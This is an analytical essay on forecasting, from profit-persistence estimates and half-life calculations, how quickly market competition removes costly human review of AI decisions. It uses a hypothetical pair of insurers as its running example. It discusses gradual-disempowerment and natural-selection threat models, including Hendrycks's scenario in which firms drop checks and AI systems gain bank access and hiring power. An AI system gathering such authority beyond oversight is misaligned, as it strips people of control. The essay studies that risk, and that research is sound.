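# Using profit persistence estimates to predict how fast costly human oversight is competed away

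## The forecast and the ideas it rests on

Profit persistence is the tendency of unusually high or low company profits to carry over from one year to the next. Economists have measured it since the 1970s, mainly to judge how well competition works. The same measurements may help predict how many years a firm that pays people to check its artificial intelligence (AI) systems can last against a rival that does not.

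In this forecast, human oversight means that people inside a firm review, approve or can stop what an AI system does, which adds wages and delay. For example, suppose two insurers settle claims with the same AI system. One employs forty reviewers, who read the system's decisions before any money goes out and can stop payments they think are wrong. The other pays claims as the system decides, without review, so it spends less on wages and its customers get their money sooner. A legislator who is considering making reviewers compulsory needs to know how quickly competition would drive the first insurer out of business without such a rule. If it would take thirty years, there is time to watch and respond, but if it would take three, a rule has to be in force before most of the evidence has arrived.

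### The argument that competition removes human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought, and that AI could end that dependence. Within the economy, they expect firms to hand authority to AI systems as these systems become better and faster at making decisions about investment and supply chains. A company that kept strict human oversight would then face a "significant competitive disadvantage", possibly so large that it could no longer compete.

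They give other reasons for the same shift. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Labour law and payroll taxes make people more expensive to employ but hardly affect AI. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, firms and workers stop investing in it, which would presumably make good reviewers scarcer and more expensive over time.

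Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it. They also doubt that oversight would always work, since AI labour may be too fast and complex for people to follow. A firm could therefore keep paying reviewers long after their reviews had stopped having any effect, so the number of years firms pay for oversight is at best an upper limit on the number of years people keep control.

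Two years earlier, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Natural selection operates wherever the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all these conditions. In a story he labels speculative and hypothetical, human overseers begin by checking an AI's output carefully. After months or years in which it needs no correction, the company removes the checks for efficiency. A firm whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year finds it easier just to ask for another campaign. Later the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors that accept them.

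The order of events in that story matters for a forecast. In Hendrycks's story, companies drop oversight because it seems to have become unnecessary, and competition then puts pressure on those that keep it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the competitive pressure is there from the start. Hendrycks also focuses mostly on selection among AI systems, which firms buy, adapt and copy. Selection among firms is a different process and may run at a different speed.

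### What the argument implies about speed

Hendrycks measures the speed of evolution in generations, and he writes that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. That may well be right about software, but it doesn't mean insurers would lose their customers that fast, because policies run for a year and people are slow to switch. One commercial example he describes at length, the rise of Google's Chrome over earlier web browsers, is part of an evolution he measures in decades. In his conclusion, he expects evolutionary pressure to be high if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is intense, but he gives no numbers for any of these.

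Kulveit and colleagues describe speed in words such as "soon" and "eventually". They include a graph in which the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero in a fixed time, with wages rising at first and then collapsing, but they assume that fixed time. Their economic figures, such as consumer spending at around 70 per cent of output, describe the whole US economy. The one dated forecast in their text is a personal judgement by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote. In 2024 he put a 50 per cent chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues derive a timescale from data on firms' profits, sales or closures.

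The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection to Hendrycks's paper in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complaining that it offered a series of verbal arguments when both biology and economics could have supplied a model. He wanted any such model to account for people choosing and recommending the AI systems that please them, and for their ability to write contracts that reward an AI for good work. The point about pleasing people applies to the two insurers. If customers trust a claim decision more when a person has read it, some of them will pay extra, and that revenue will cover part of the reviewers' wages.

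Economists have since built models. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study profit-maximising firms whose AI helps to produce more AI, and ask how far market forces can keep out machines that distort production in favour of machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the replacement of workers and concludes that "no firm can afford to be the one that holds back." In its model, the problem is worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, not among dominant technology firms. Because the model has a single period and identical firms, it can show where firms end up but not how many years they take to get there or how long an unusual firm survives.

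*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes keeping a "human in the loop" as unstable. Checking becomes the bottleneck as AI does more of the work, and a firm that deploys unchecked AI keeps the gains while others bear the risk of disaster. The paper also predicts large profits for businesses that can verify AI output and take on liability for it, which would give some firms a commercial reason to keep checking.

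Other recent works are just as firm that human oversight will decline. In a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), executives who try to restore it put their companies at "a decisive disadvantage". *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) says the erosion of board oversight is "just a matter of time", and that the timing depends on when machines overtake people at the relevant tasks, including monitoring. A forecaster needs to know how long this will take.

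### Abnormal profit and the ways a costly practice disappears

Economists have published many measurements of abnormal profit, and these seem to supply the missing number. A firm's abnormal profit is its profit rate minus the average rate of the firms in its comparison group. If comparable firms earn 10 per cent on their assets, a firm that earns 14 per cent has an abnormal profit of plus 4 points, and one that earns 7 per cent has minus 3. Textbooks often use a slightly different benchmark, the return that the owners could have earned elsewhere. Other things equal, an insurer that pays forty reviewers and gets nothing back for it will have a negative abnormal profit.

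Competition should pull both kinds of firm back towards the average. Mueller (2010) sets out the reasoning in *The persistence of profits above the norm*. Profits signal that customers want more of something than the market supplies, and losses signal the opposite. If money and people are free to move, they leave loss-making activities for profitable ones until risk-adjusted returns are equal everywhere. Surprises arrive all the time, so profit rates are never equal on any given day, but over the long run each firm's rate should move towards a common level.

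The economist Adelina Gschwandtner, who traces research on profit persistence back to Mueller's studies of 1977 and 1986, calls the evidence a puzzle because competition should eliminate differences in profit in the long run but does not seem to. Possible explanations include barriers that keep new competitors out and a steady run of new products.

A profit rate is only a number in a firm's accounts, and the forecast is about a practice. A costly practice can disappear from a market in three ways:

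- **Imitation.** A firm sees its rivals manage without the practice and drops it. The company in Hendrycks's story drops its checks without looking at any rival, and the effect on oversight is the same.
- **Loss of sales.** A firm keeps the practice, charges more or serves its customers more slowly, and so grows less than its rivals or shrinks.
- **Exit.** A firm keeps the practice until it closes or its owners sell up.

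Market selection is the shift of business from higher-cost firms to lower-cost ones, which happens when higher-cost firms lose sales or exit the market. Imitation does not shift business this way, since the same firms can keep serving the same customers.

Some invented figures show how the three combine. Suppose ten insurers of equal size all employ reviewers, so people check 100 per cent of the business. Three of them dismiss their reviewers, and the share falls to 70 per cent, although no insurer has closed and no customer has moved. Over the following years the three grow from 30 to 50 per cent of the market because they are cheaper, so the share under oversight falls to 50 per cent even though no other insurer has changed its policy. Then one of the seven insurers that still employ reviewers closes and its customers all go to the three, which leaves about 43 per cent. Six of the original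 ten firms still employ reviewers, so counting firms shows a smaller decline than counting claims.

### Why profit persistence looks like a clock

Profit persistence is an attractive basis for the forecast because it already comes in units of time. Economists relate a firm's abnormal profit this year to its abnormal profit last year, and use the fraction that carries over to estimate how quickly the gap closes. They have done this for many groups of firms over several decades. The argument is that oversight costs money and so pushes a firm's profit below the average, that competition removes departures from the average, and that the number of years this takes is therefore the number of years oversight can last. The last step is weak because it assumes that a profit gap and the practice behind it disappear together.

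People who accept the inference can still draw opposite conclusions from it. One is that convergence is slow, so human oversight is safe for a long time. *Evolution of the largest US corporations 1950-2000* follows the 500 largest US companies of 1950 and reports that a significant number had abnormal profits that lasted through fifty years. If such differences can last for half a century, the small expense of a few reviewers' wages seems sustainable too. But a firm can earn above-average profits for decades because of a strong brand or a dominant position, and this is poor evidence that another firm could stay below the average for as long.

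Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, had earlier argued from evolutionary theory that selection among companies is weak in any case. He was responding to the claim that competition for limited resources always produces selection pressure, and he asked how much it produces. He used the Price equation, in which the average of a trait changes only to the extent that the trait is associated with faster reproduction and is passed to the next generation. He conceded that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but argued that companies pass on their character poorly because much of it depends on a few leaders, who cannot be duplicated. In his example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, while he estimated at most ten generations for corporations.

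This is a good argument against expecting markets to evolve intricate new kinds of company. It has less force against the loss of oversight, because a firm needs no intricate design to stop doing something. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay made the general point that a single step of selection can have large results without any new complex structure.

The opposite conclusion is that AI makes the old numbers useless. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the case for it in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay about companies in which every worker and manager is an AI able to do nearly anything a person can. He expects such firms to be "selected-for at unprecedented speed". He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market because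 they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An AI firm could copy its best engineer, its best team or its whole management, and grow as fast as it could buy computing power, whereas the firms in twentieth-century profit data all had to hire and train people.

Patel gives himself only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and part of his account counts against his forecast. When labour is easy to copy, he writes, a firm's value lies in its intellectual property and in the knowledge and data of its industry, which competitors cannot get without theft. A successful AI firm might then expand very quickly while its rivals found it harder than before to imitate. A single figure for profit persistence combines the speed of expansion with the speed of imitation.

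Much of the disagreement is about what AI would change. It might widen the cost gaps between firms while customers kept responding to a gap of a given size much as they always have. The old data would then still give the rate of response, and a forecaster would apply it to a larger gap. Or AI might change the response itself, for instance if software agents did the purchasing and moved to a cheaper supplier the same day. In that case, the old data would understate the competitive pressure, perhaps badly. Evidence on how markets responded to unusually large gaps in the past gives some way to test between these possibilities.

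To forecast a number of years for the two insurers, a forecaster therefore has to take several steps in order. The forecaster first chooses an estimate of profit persistence, converts it into a half-life (the time in which a gap shrinks to half its size), and checks which gap that half-life describes. The forecaster next estimates how strongly markets favour cheaper firms and how much human oversight costs. The last steps are to compare the cost gaps that AI may open with those of the past, test whether larger gaps bring faster selection, and add the firms that choose to drop oversight themselves.

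## Choosing a persistence estimate and turning it into a half-life

Nearly every study of profit persistence fits one equation to companies' yearly accounts:

π(t) = α + λπ(t−1) + ε(t)

Here π(t) is a firm's abnormal profit in year t, and π(t−1) is the same figure for the year before. The coefficient λ (lambda) is profit persistence, the share of last year's abnormal profit that carries over into this year. The constant α (alpha) is an amount the firm gains or loses every year, whatever happened the year before. The last term, ε (epsilon), is the effect of the year's surprises, such as a lost lawsuit or a winter with few storms, and it averages out to zero over time.

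Economists have used this form since Mueller's work of 1986. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2013), in *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns*, repeat Paul Geroski's reason for it, which is that a firm's profits depend on the threat of new competitors entering its market, and that threat depends on the firm's earlier profits. Eklund and Lappi (2018), in *Product regulations and persistence of profits*, derive the same equation from an idea of Mueller's. Suppose a firm's abnormal profit has a permanent part, p, and a temporary part that shrinks each year to λ times its previous size, apart from new surprises. Last year's temporary part was π(t−1) − p, so this year's profit is p + λ(π(t−1) − p) + ε, where ε is this year's surprise. Multiplying out gives the standard equation with α = (1−λ)p, so the firm's long-run profit level is p = α/(1−λ).

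An insurer with λ = 0.62 and α = −0.38 percentage points has a long-run level of −0.38/(1 − 0.62) = −1, or 1 point below the average. If it starts 5 points below the average, the equation predicts −0.38 + 0.62 × (−5) = −3.48 points for next year. Its distance from the long-run level falls from 4 points to 2.48, which is 62 per cent of what it was.

### From λ to a number of years

Without new surprises, each year multiplies that distance by λ, so after t years a fraction λ^t remains. The half-life is the t at which λ^t = 0.5. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives t × ln λ = ln 0.5, and therefore

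half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ

The time until 90 per cent of the gap has gone is ln 0.1 / ln λ, which is always about 3.3 times the half-life.

| λ | Half-life (years) | Time to 90% erosion (years) | Gap left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 0.62 | 1.45 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 21.9 | 59% |

Errors in λ change the half-life much more when λ is high. An estimate of 0.62 that could be off by 0.05 in either direction implies a half-life of 1.2 to 1.7 years, while the same uncertainty around 0.9 implies 4.3 to 13.5 years.

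The formula also needs a λ between 0 and 1. If λ is negative, profits alternate each year between above and below their long-run level, and the formula gives no half-life. Half-lives well under a year are also somewhat suspect, because the data are annual and the formula interpolates between two sets of accounts.

### The main estimates

The most convenient figure for a forecast comes from *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (Fama and French, 2000). Fama and French fitted a partial adjustment model, in which profitability closes a fixed fraction of its distance from the mean each year, and estimated that fraction at about 38 per cent. The remaining 62 per cent carries over, so λ is about 0.62. According to Gschwandtner and Hauser, the data covered more than 2,000 US firms over 32 years. The single rate is a simplification, since Fama and French also found that profits revert faster when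 they are extreme or below the mean.

Gschwandtner and Hauser consider 62 per cent very much in line with the rest of the literature. They rely partly on a study of British companies by Cable and Jackson, which found lasting persistence in around 60 per cent of firms. But the share of firms with lasting persistence is little evidence of how much of a firm's profit carries over each year. Others give lower figures for the same literature. Eklund and Lappi write that research usually finds a λ of 0.50 or less, and Puziak (2017), in *The Persistence of Abnormal Returns*, puts most cases at around 0.4.

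The early estimates already differed. Mueller's mean for the United States was 0.49 in his 1986 work and 0.18 in his 1990 work. The difference may come partly from how he measured profit, because in 1986 he expressed each firm's profit relative to profits in general and in 1990 he used the plain return on capital. In one of the first comparisons between countries, published in 1988, Geroski and Jacquemin found 0.49 for the United Kingdom and 0.41 for France and Germany.

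Two later papers by Gschwandtner cover half a century of US manufacturing. *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* (Gschwandtner, 2004) compares companies that survived from 1950 to 1999 with large companies of 1950 that disappeared during that period. *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) divides the same half-century into four overlapping periods of about 20 years and draws a new sample for each, so it can include companies founded after 1950.

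| Study | Country and years | Firms | Mean λ | Half-life (years) | 90% erosion (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama and French | US, 32 years | over 2,000 | 0.62 | 1.45 | 4.8 |
| Mueller 1986, cited by Gschwandtner | US, 1950–72 | survivors | 0.49 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Mueller 1990, cited by Puziak | US, within 1950–84 | survivors | 0.18 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Geroski and Jacquemin, cited by Puziak | UK, published 1988 | survivors | 0.49 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
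| Geroski and Jacquemin, cited by Puziak | France and Germany, published 1988 | survivors | 0.41 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Gschwandtner, survivors | US, 1950–99 | 85 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Gschwandtner, exiters | US, 10 years or more within 1950–99 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Gschwandtner, four periods | US, 1950–72 | 88 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| | US, 1960–80 | 137 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| | US, 1970–90 | 101 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
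| | US, 1980–99 | 92 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Forecasts should not use the figures for 1970–90 and 1980–99 without adjustment. In the 1970–90 sample, 43 per cent of firms had a negative λ, which Gschwandtner thinks could reflect companies that alternated between profit and loss in a volatile period. Averaging these with the positive values gives a λ close to zero, and therefore a half-life of about two months, which describes hardly any actual firm.

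Estimates this scattered need to be combined. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, combined those from 36 papers in a meta-regression, a method for finding which features of the studies explain the differences between their estimates. He describes the overall degree of persistence as "mediocre". The estimates varied more than they should have, a sign that journals had favoured statistically significant results, particularly findings of persistence. A forecaster who simply averaged the published values would therefore get a λ that is too high and a half-life that is too long. In an invented example, if the published average were 0.5 and the true one 0.4, correcting the error would shorten the half-life from twelve months to nine.

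Hirsch also found that estimates differ between developed and developing countries and vary with the statistical method and the period. Even a corrected average would therefore combine estimates that aren't directly comparable, so the forecaster still has to decide which kind of study resembles the case at hand.

### How the sample and the method move the answer

Most of these studies include only companies that survived for the whole period. Survivors are on average more successful, and a forecast about firms under pressure needs to include the failures too. In Gschwandtner's comparison, the difference in λ is modest. Survivors average 0.34. For exiters, she reports 0.19 in the text, but her three groups of exiters average 0.23. Averaging the absolute values of λ narrows the gap to 0.37 against 0.31. Using exiters instead of survivors changes the half-life by about two months.

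However, this comparison leaves out many of the firms that matter most. Gschwandtner began with more than 300 exiters and dropped 45 because they had less than ten years of data, so a company that failed within a decade could not appear. She then kept only stationary series, those in which a statistical test showed that shocks fade. This left 72 exiters and 85 of the original 187 survivors. The test tends to discard firms whose profits revert slowly, which lowers the average λ, though it also discards many series just because they are short. Gschwandtner reports that results for all 187 survivors did not differ substantially.

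Leaving the market is also an unreliable sign of failure. Most of the firms that left merged or sold themselves to another company, and about one in eight had a projected long-run profit significantly above the norm. An insurer with reviewers that sold itself to a larger rival would count as an exit whether or not the buyer kept the reviewers.

The next choice is whether to estimate a separate λ for each firm and average the results, as Mueller and Gschwandtner did, or to pool all firms and estimate a single λ. Separate estimates allow for differences between firms, but they are too low on average when the series are short. A standard approximation for this bias is −(1 + 3λ)/T, where T is the number of years. If the true λ is 0.5, the average estimate will be about 0.375 with twenty years of data and 0.45 with fifty. This may partly explain why Gschwandtner's 20-year samples produce lower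 values than her 50-year series. The publication bias that Hirsch found works in the opposite direction, and we can't tell from the table which bias is larger.

Using an average λ across firms in the half-life formula causes a further problem, because the average can describe the first year well but badly underestimate how much of the original gaps remains later. If half the firms in a market have a λ of 0.1 and half have 0.9, the average is 0.5, which implies that 3 per cent of the original gaps will remain after five years. In fact about 30 per cent will remain, nearly all of it in the slow firms.

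Pooling firms avoids very short series, but it has to separate temporary differences from permanent ones. Suppose one firm always earns 5 points above the average and another always earns 5 points below. A pooled equation with a single α would give a λ close to 1, or near-perfect persistence, even though neither firm has a temporary gap to close. Giving each firm its own α solves this but brings back the downward error of short series. Eklund and Lappi (about 19,000 firms in 30 countries, 1998 to 2013) and Puziak (5,303 Polish manufacturers, 2006 to 2014) addressed both problems with the generalised method of moments, which uses older observations as substitutes for the ones that cause the error.

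Puziak's raw figures provide a check on the assumption of a constant half-life. The correlation between firms' returns on assets in 2006 and in 2007 was 0.59. If every firm were returning to the same level at one constant rate, the correlation would be multiplied by 0.59 each year, falling to about 0.07 after five years and 0.015 after eight. The actual correlations after five and eight years were 0.32 and 0.17. Profit differences among these firms faded quickly at first and then much more slowly, which is what we would expect if some of the differences were permanent or if some firms adjusted far more slowly than others. Puziak kept only companies with complete data for all nine years, so the figures also exclude firms that closed.

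A slow tail could in principle come from using one lag, which assumes that only last year's profit matters. Gschwandtner tried equations with up to four lags for each firm and used a statistical criterion to pick the best. One lag was enough for 78 per cent of survivors and 63 per cent of exiters. For the rest, she added up the coefficients on all the lags to obtain λ, and the half-life formula does not apply exactly to such a sum. In an equation with two lags and a coefficient of 0.3 on each, a one-year shock of 10 points leaves 3 points after one year and 3.9 points after two, and takes about six years to fall below 1 point. With a single lag and a coefficient of 0.6, the same shock leaves 6 points after one year but falls below 1 point within five years. The error in this example is about a year, which is small compared with the differences between studies.

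A profit rate also depends on which costs are subtracted and what the result is divided by. Gschwandtner divided after-tax income by total assets and compared the result with the median of a much larger group of companies. Frank and Gao (2025), in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, also deduct what investors could have earned on the firm's assets elsewhere. They show that differences in definition partly explain why well-known papers report opposite trends in US profits. In their data, the simple average of profits across public companies has been negative since the 1980s because so many small ones lose money. A firm that broke even would be above that average, so the reviewers' employer could have a positive abnormal profit merely because of its comparison group.

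Errors in the accounts bias the estimate of λ. If a quarter of the variation in reported profit is random accounting error, a true λ of 0.62 will be estimated at about 0.47. Practices that spread a cost over several years, such as depreciation, make profits look more persistent than they are.

Persistence also varies by similar amounts across industries and countries. *Profit persistence in the food industry* (Hirsch and Gschwandtner, 2013) finds less persistence in European food processing than in other manufacturing, and attributes this to strong competition and the power of large retailers. The values Puziak cites from Hirsch and Gschwandtner's work range from 0.06 in Belgium to 0.23 in the United Kingdom. The retailers seem to benefit from that power. *Profitability and profit persistence in EU food retailing* (Hirsch, Lanter and Finger) finds high persistence among 12,786 food retailers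 in France, Spain and Sweden, and higher persistence still among the leading chains. Glen, Lee and Singh (2003) were surprised to find lower persistence in seven developing economies than in advanced ones (*Corporate profitability and the dynamics of competition in emerging markets*). For the two insurers, the ideal estimate would come from insurance companies in their own country.

### Whether persistence has risen

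An old estimate would be misleading if large firms had since become better protected from competition, as some economists believe. In *Explaining the persistence of profits*, Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner (2008) considered it unrealistic to assume that λ stays fixed for 20 years or more. They let it vary with industry conditions and found higher persistence among US firms in industries that a few companies dominated.

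For the United States, the newest evidence is against a general rise in persistence. Frank and Gao followed public companies from 1971 to 2022. The largest fifth pulled away from the median firm in both size and profitability, yet about 30 per cent of top-fifth firms exited within five years, in both recent and earlier decades. High profit was also much less persistent than large size. However, fewer new firms have entered since 2000. Frank and Gao measured movements between groups and out of the sample, so their 30 per cent can't be used as λ in the half-life formula, but it gives no reason to replace 0.62 with a much higher value.

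*Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) covers a century and finds that the top US manufacturers of the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s mostly date from around 1900. This suggests great stability, but there was also substantial turnover at the top, and the paper finds no such long-lived generation in retail and wholesale. The age of a leading company is therefore weak evidence about how long its profits last. *The invisible hand as an emergent property* (2025) reports that returns on equity converged across industries between 2018 and 2023, using data on more than 750,000 firms in 14 EU countries. However, industry averages can converge while lasting gaps remain between firms in the same industry, and two dates are not enough to estimate a yearly rate.

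*Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability* (Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković, 2020) examines where profits end up, using data on 5,266 US companies, of which 498 survived from 1980 to 2012. These survivors held 72 per cent of the sample's assets. Their typical return on assets was about 9.5 per cent a year, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that they all shared the same average and volatility. Among shorter-lived firms, average profitability still differed more than twenty years after entry.

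Gschwandtner had run a similar test on her 85 survivors and clearly rejected a common long-run profit level. The two studies cover different years and measure profit differently; Mundt and colleagues used operating income, before tax and interest. Also, failing to reject a common level does not establish that there is one. If Mundt and colleagues are right, a firm that lasts for decades can expect its abnormal profit to fade to nothing, as the simplest forecast assumes. But they selected firms that had survived, and the insurer paying for reviewers does not know in advance whether it will survive.

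### The naive forecast

A reader who wanted one number would probably choose λ = 0.62. It comes from a large sample and describes a typical yearly rate, and the evidence on recent decades does not require a higher value. It is also higher than most other estimates, so it implies slower erosion. That makes it a less cautious choice for a legislator worried about acting too late. With Puziak's typical value of 0.4, 90 per cent erosion would take 2.5 years.

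Suppose the insurer with forty reviewers earns 4 points less than the average because it pays them, and that the long-run level of this gap is zero. With λ = 0.62, the gap shrinks to about 2.5 points after one year, 1.5 after two, 1.0 after three and 0.6 after four. After five years it is below 0.4 points, less than a tenth of its original size.

The naive forecast assumes that reviewers disappear at the same rate as the gap closes. Half of human oversight would then be gone about a year and a half after rivals stopped paying for it, and most of it within about five years.

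## Checking what a profit half-life measures

The insurer pays its forty reviewers' wages every year, so in the persistence equation their cost belongs in the constant α, and no value of λ removes it. The naive forecast instead treats the insurer's 4-point gap as a temporary loss, like the one a bad storm season leaves behind.

### A standing cost lowers the long-run level

The permanent part of a firm's profit can come from continued spending. Wiberg (2009) argues in *Persistence of Profits and the Systematic Search for Knowledge* that firms that keep spending on research and development can stay above the normal return even where nothing keeps competitors out, because they renew their advantage as rivals erode it. Conversely, reviewers who bring in no extra revenue are a yearly expense that keeps a firm below the normal return for as long as it pays them.

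Suppose the reviewers cost the insurer 2 points of return on its assets, nearly all its rivals have stopped employing any, and λ is 0.62. The insurer's long-run profit level is then −2, so α = (1 − 0.62) × (−2) = −0.76. The table shows two such insurers, one that starts at the average and one that starts 5 points below it after a storm. Both keep all their reviewers throughout.

| Year | Abnormal profit, starting at the average | Abnormal profit, starting after a storm |
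|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.00 |
| 1 | −0.76 | −3.86 |
| 2 | −1.23 | −3.15 |
| 3 | −1.52 | −2.71 |
| 4 | −1.70 | −2.44 |
| 5 | −1.82 | −2.27 |
| 10 | −1.98 | −2.03 |

In both columns the distance from −2 halves about every 1.5 years, the same half-life as in the naive forecast. After ten years both insurers earn about 2 points less than the average, and oversight is fully in place. Someone who saw only the first five years of the storm-hit insurer's accounts might think the market was removing the oversight cost, when only the storm losses were fading.

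The slow decline in the first column comes partly from the form of the equation. If all the rivals dismissed their reviewers on the same day, the insurer's abnormal profit could fall by the full 2 points at once. There would be no temporary part to fade, so λ would play no role.

The shortfall also depends on how many rivals still employ reviewers, since abnormal profit compares a firm with the average. Suppose reviewers cost each of ten equal insurers 2 points, and prices stay fixed. When one insurer drops its reviewers, the average rises by 0.2 points, leaving the other nine 0.2 points below it. When nine have dropped them, the one that still has reviewers is 1.8 points below the average. Its α has fallen although its costs haven't changed, so a study that assumed one α for the whole period would describe neither stage well.

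Some firms settle at below-average profits and survive. *Tracing the dynamics of competition* (Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, 2005) follows six large US companies from 1950 to 1999. One of them, the steelmaker WHX, had a positive λ and a long-run profit level significantly below normal. It earned less than the average for most of that period and filed for bankruptcy in 1985, but was still operating in 1999.

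Firms like WHX are fairly common. Cable and Gschwandtner (2004), in *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, studied 156 US companies with complete accounts for the same fifty years. The standard equation projected long-run profitability significantly below the average for 22 per cent of them. A more flexible method, which separates a firm's trend from its cycles, placed 34 per cent below the average at the end of the period. The two methods put only about 60 per cent of firms in the same category, so the exact share is uncertain. In older studies of rich countries that Glen and colleagues tabulate, the share ranges from 14 per cent in Canada to 33 per cent in the United States.

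These examples show that firms can survive with below-average profits, but not how likely they are to do so, because Cable and Gschwandtner's sample excludes every firm that disappeared. The benchmark may also be too high. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, following Mueller, note that average profit may include some monopoly profit. If it does, a firm slightly below the average could be earning an ordinary competitive return.

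A forecaster can't work out the long-run level from λ either. Glen and colleagues studied firms in seven developing economies and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.30 between λ and the long-run level. In five of those economies, the correlation was not statistically different from zero. Gschwandtner and Hauser repeat Mueller's advice to look at both measures together. The naive forecast uses λ and sets the long-run level to zero, which in effect assumes that the insurer will stop paying for oversight or find a way to recover the cost.

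### What the theory behind the equation covers

Geroski set out his justification of the persistence equation, the threat of entry, in *Modeling persistent profitability* (1990), a chapter in a book that Mueller edited. In a simple version, let E(t) be that threat in year t:

π(t) − π(t−1) = a − bE(t) + u(t)

E(t) = cπ(t−1) + v(t)

Here b is how much a given threat cuts profit, c is how strongly high profit raises the threat, a is a constant, and u and v are surprises. Economists call E a latent variable because nobody can observe it: a company that considers selling insurance and decides against it leaves no record in the accounts. Substituting the second equation into the first removes it:

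π(t) = a + (1 − bc)π(t−1) + u(t) − bv(t)

This is the persistence equation, with α = a and λ = 1 − bc. A λ of 0.62 means that bc is 0.38, but we can't use accounts to estimate b and c separately. A market in which high profits attract many rivals who each reduce profits slightly can have the same λ as one in which high profits attract a few rivals who cut prices sharply.

Profit can fall without actual entry or imitation, as Geroski and Jacquemin (1988) point out in *The Persistence of Profits*. An insurer that fears a new competitor may cut its premiums before one appears. Its profit then falls, although the same firms are still checking the same claims in the same way.

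The theory applies better to high profits than to low ones. When profits are low across a market, entry stops, some firms leave, and prices recover for those that remain. That helps an insurer whose whole market is doing badly, but not one whose profit is low because it pays reviewers and its rivals do not. A potential entrant would compare the market's premiums with its own costs, which include no reviewers, and find the market as attractive as before.

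In the theory, competition from new technology also doesn't affect λ. Suppose AI makes it cheap to found an insurer that has no reviewers. The new competition doesn't depend on last year's profits, so it enters through v, and if it lasts, it lowers α. λ would stay the same even as the pressure on an insurer that employs reviewers grew. Cable and Gschwandtner call Geroski's interpretation widely accepted but cite two critiques of it.

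Profits return to normal for many reasons besides entry. *The Persistence of Bank Profits* (Levonian, 1994) lists luck, advantages that fade on their own, imitation, rivalry between existing firms, customers who move to substitutes, and suppliers or workers who take a share of the gains. Loss-making firms may drop unsuccessful products and processes, reduce capacity or leave the market. In the insurer's case, these processes have very different effects on oversight.

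| What closes the insurer's profit gap | What happens to its reviewers |
|---|---|
| A bad year passes or an accounting error reverses | They stay |
| The insurer saves money on something else, such as offices | They stay |
| Weaker competitors leave and premiums rise | They stay |
| Customers start paying more for reviewed decisions | They stay, and their jobs become safer |
| The insurer decides that reviewing is an unsuccessful process | They go |
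| The insurer closes | They go |

Levonian found that losses at US banks fade faster than high profits. He inferred this from share prices, so the finding describes what investors expected. Wiberg cites a 1985 study of firms by Connolly and Schwartz that found the same asymmetry. But a quick recovery from losses shouldn't much reassure a legislator who wants to keep oversight, because dismissing staff is one of the faster ways to recover.

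The profit rate itself combines parts that fade at different speeds. Glen and colleagues separated it into profit per unit of sales and capital per unit of sales. Capital per unit of sales was more persistent on average in all seven countries (in Korea, its λ was 0.53, against 0.37 for profit per unit of sales). This could mean that efficiency outlasts market power, but they also discuss the possibility that firms adjust their capital slowly. For a third to almost half of individual firms, profit per unit of sales was more persistent. Reviewers' wages mainly affect profit per unit of sales, so a λ for the overall profit rate may not describe the part that matters here.

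### The same λ with different amounts of oversight

A hypothetical example shows how much changes in profit and oversight can differ. Two insurance markets, one on the coast and one inland, each have 100 insurers. All the insurers have reviewers and earn 4 points less than financial companies in general.

On the coast, a hurricane caused the losses. Customers there pay enough extra for reviewed decisions to cover the reviewers' wages, so no insurer there has a reason to dismiss them, and 38 per cent of the remaining shortfall disappears each year as the insurers recover. Inland, the reviewers' wages cause the whole shortfall. Each year, 38 per cent of the insurers that still have reviewers dismiss them, and their profits return to the average at once.

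| Year | Average shortfall in both markets (points) | Coastal insurers with reviewers | Inland insurers with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 100 | 62 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 100 | 38 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 100 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 100 | 9 |

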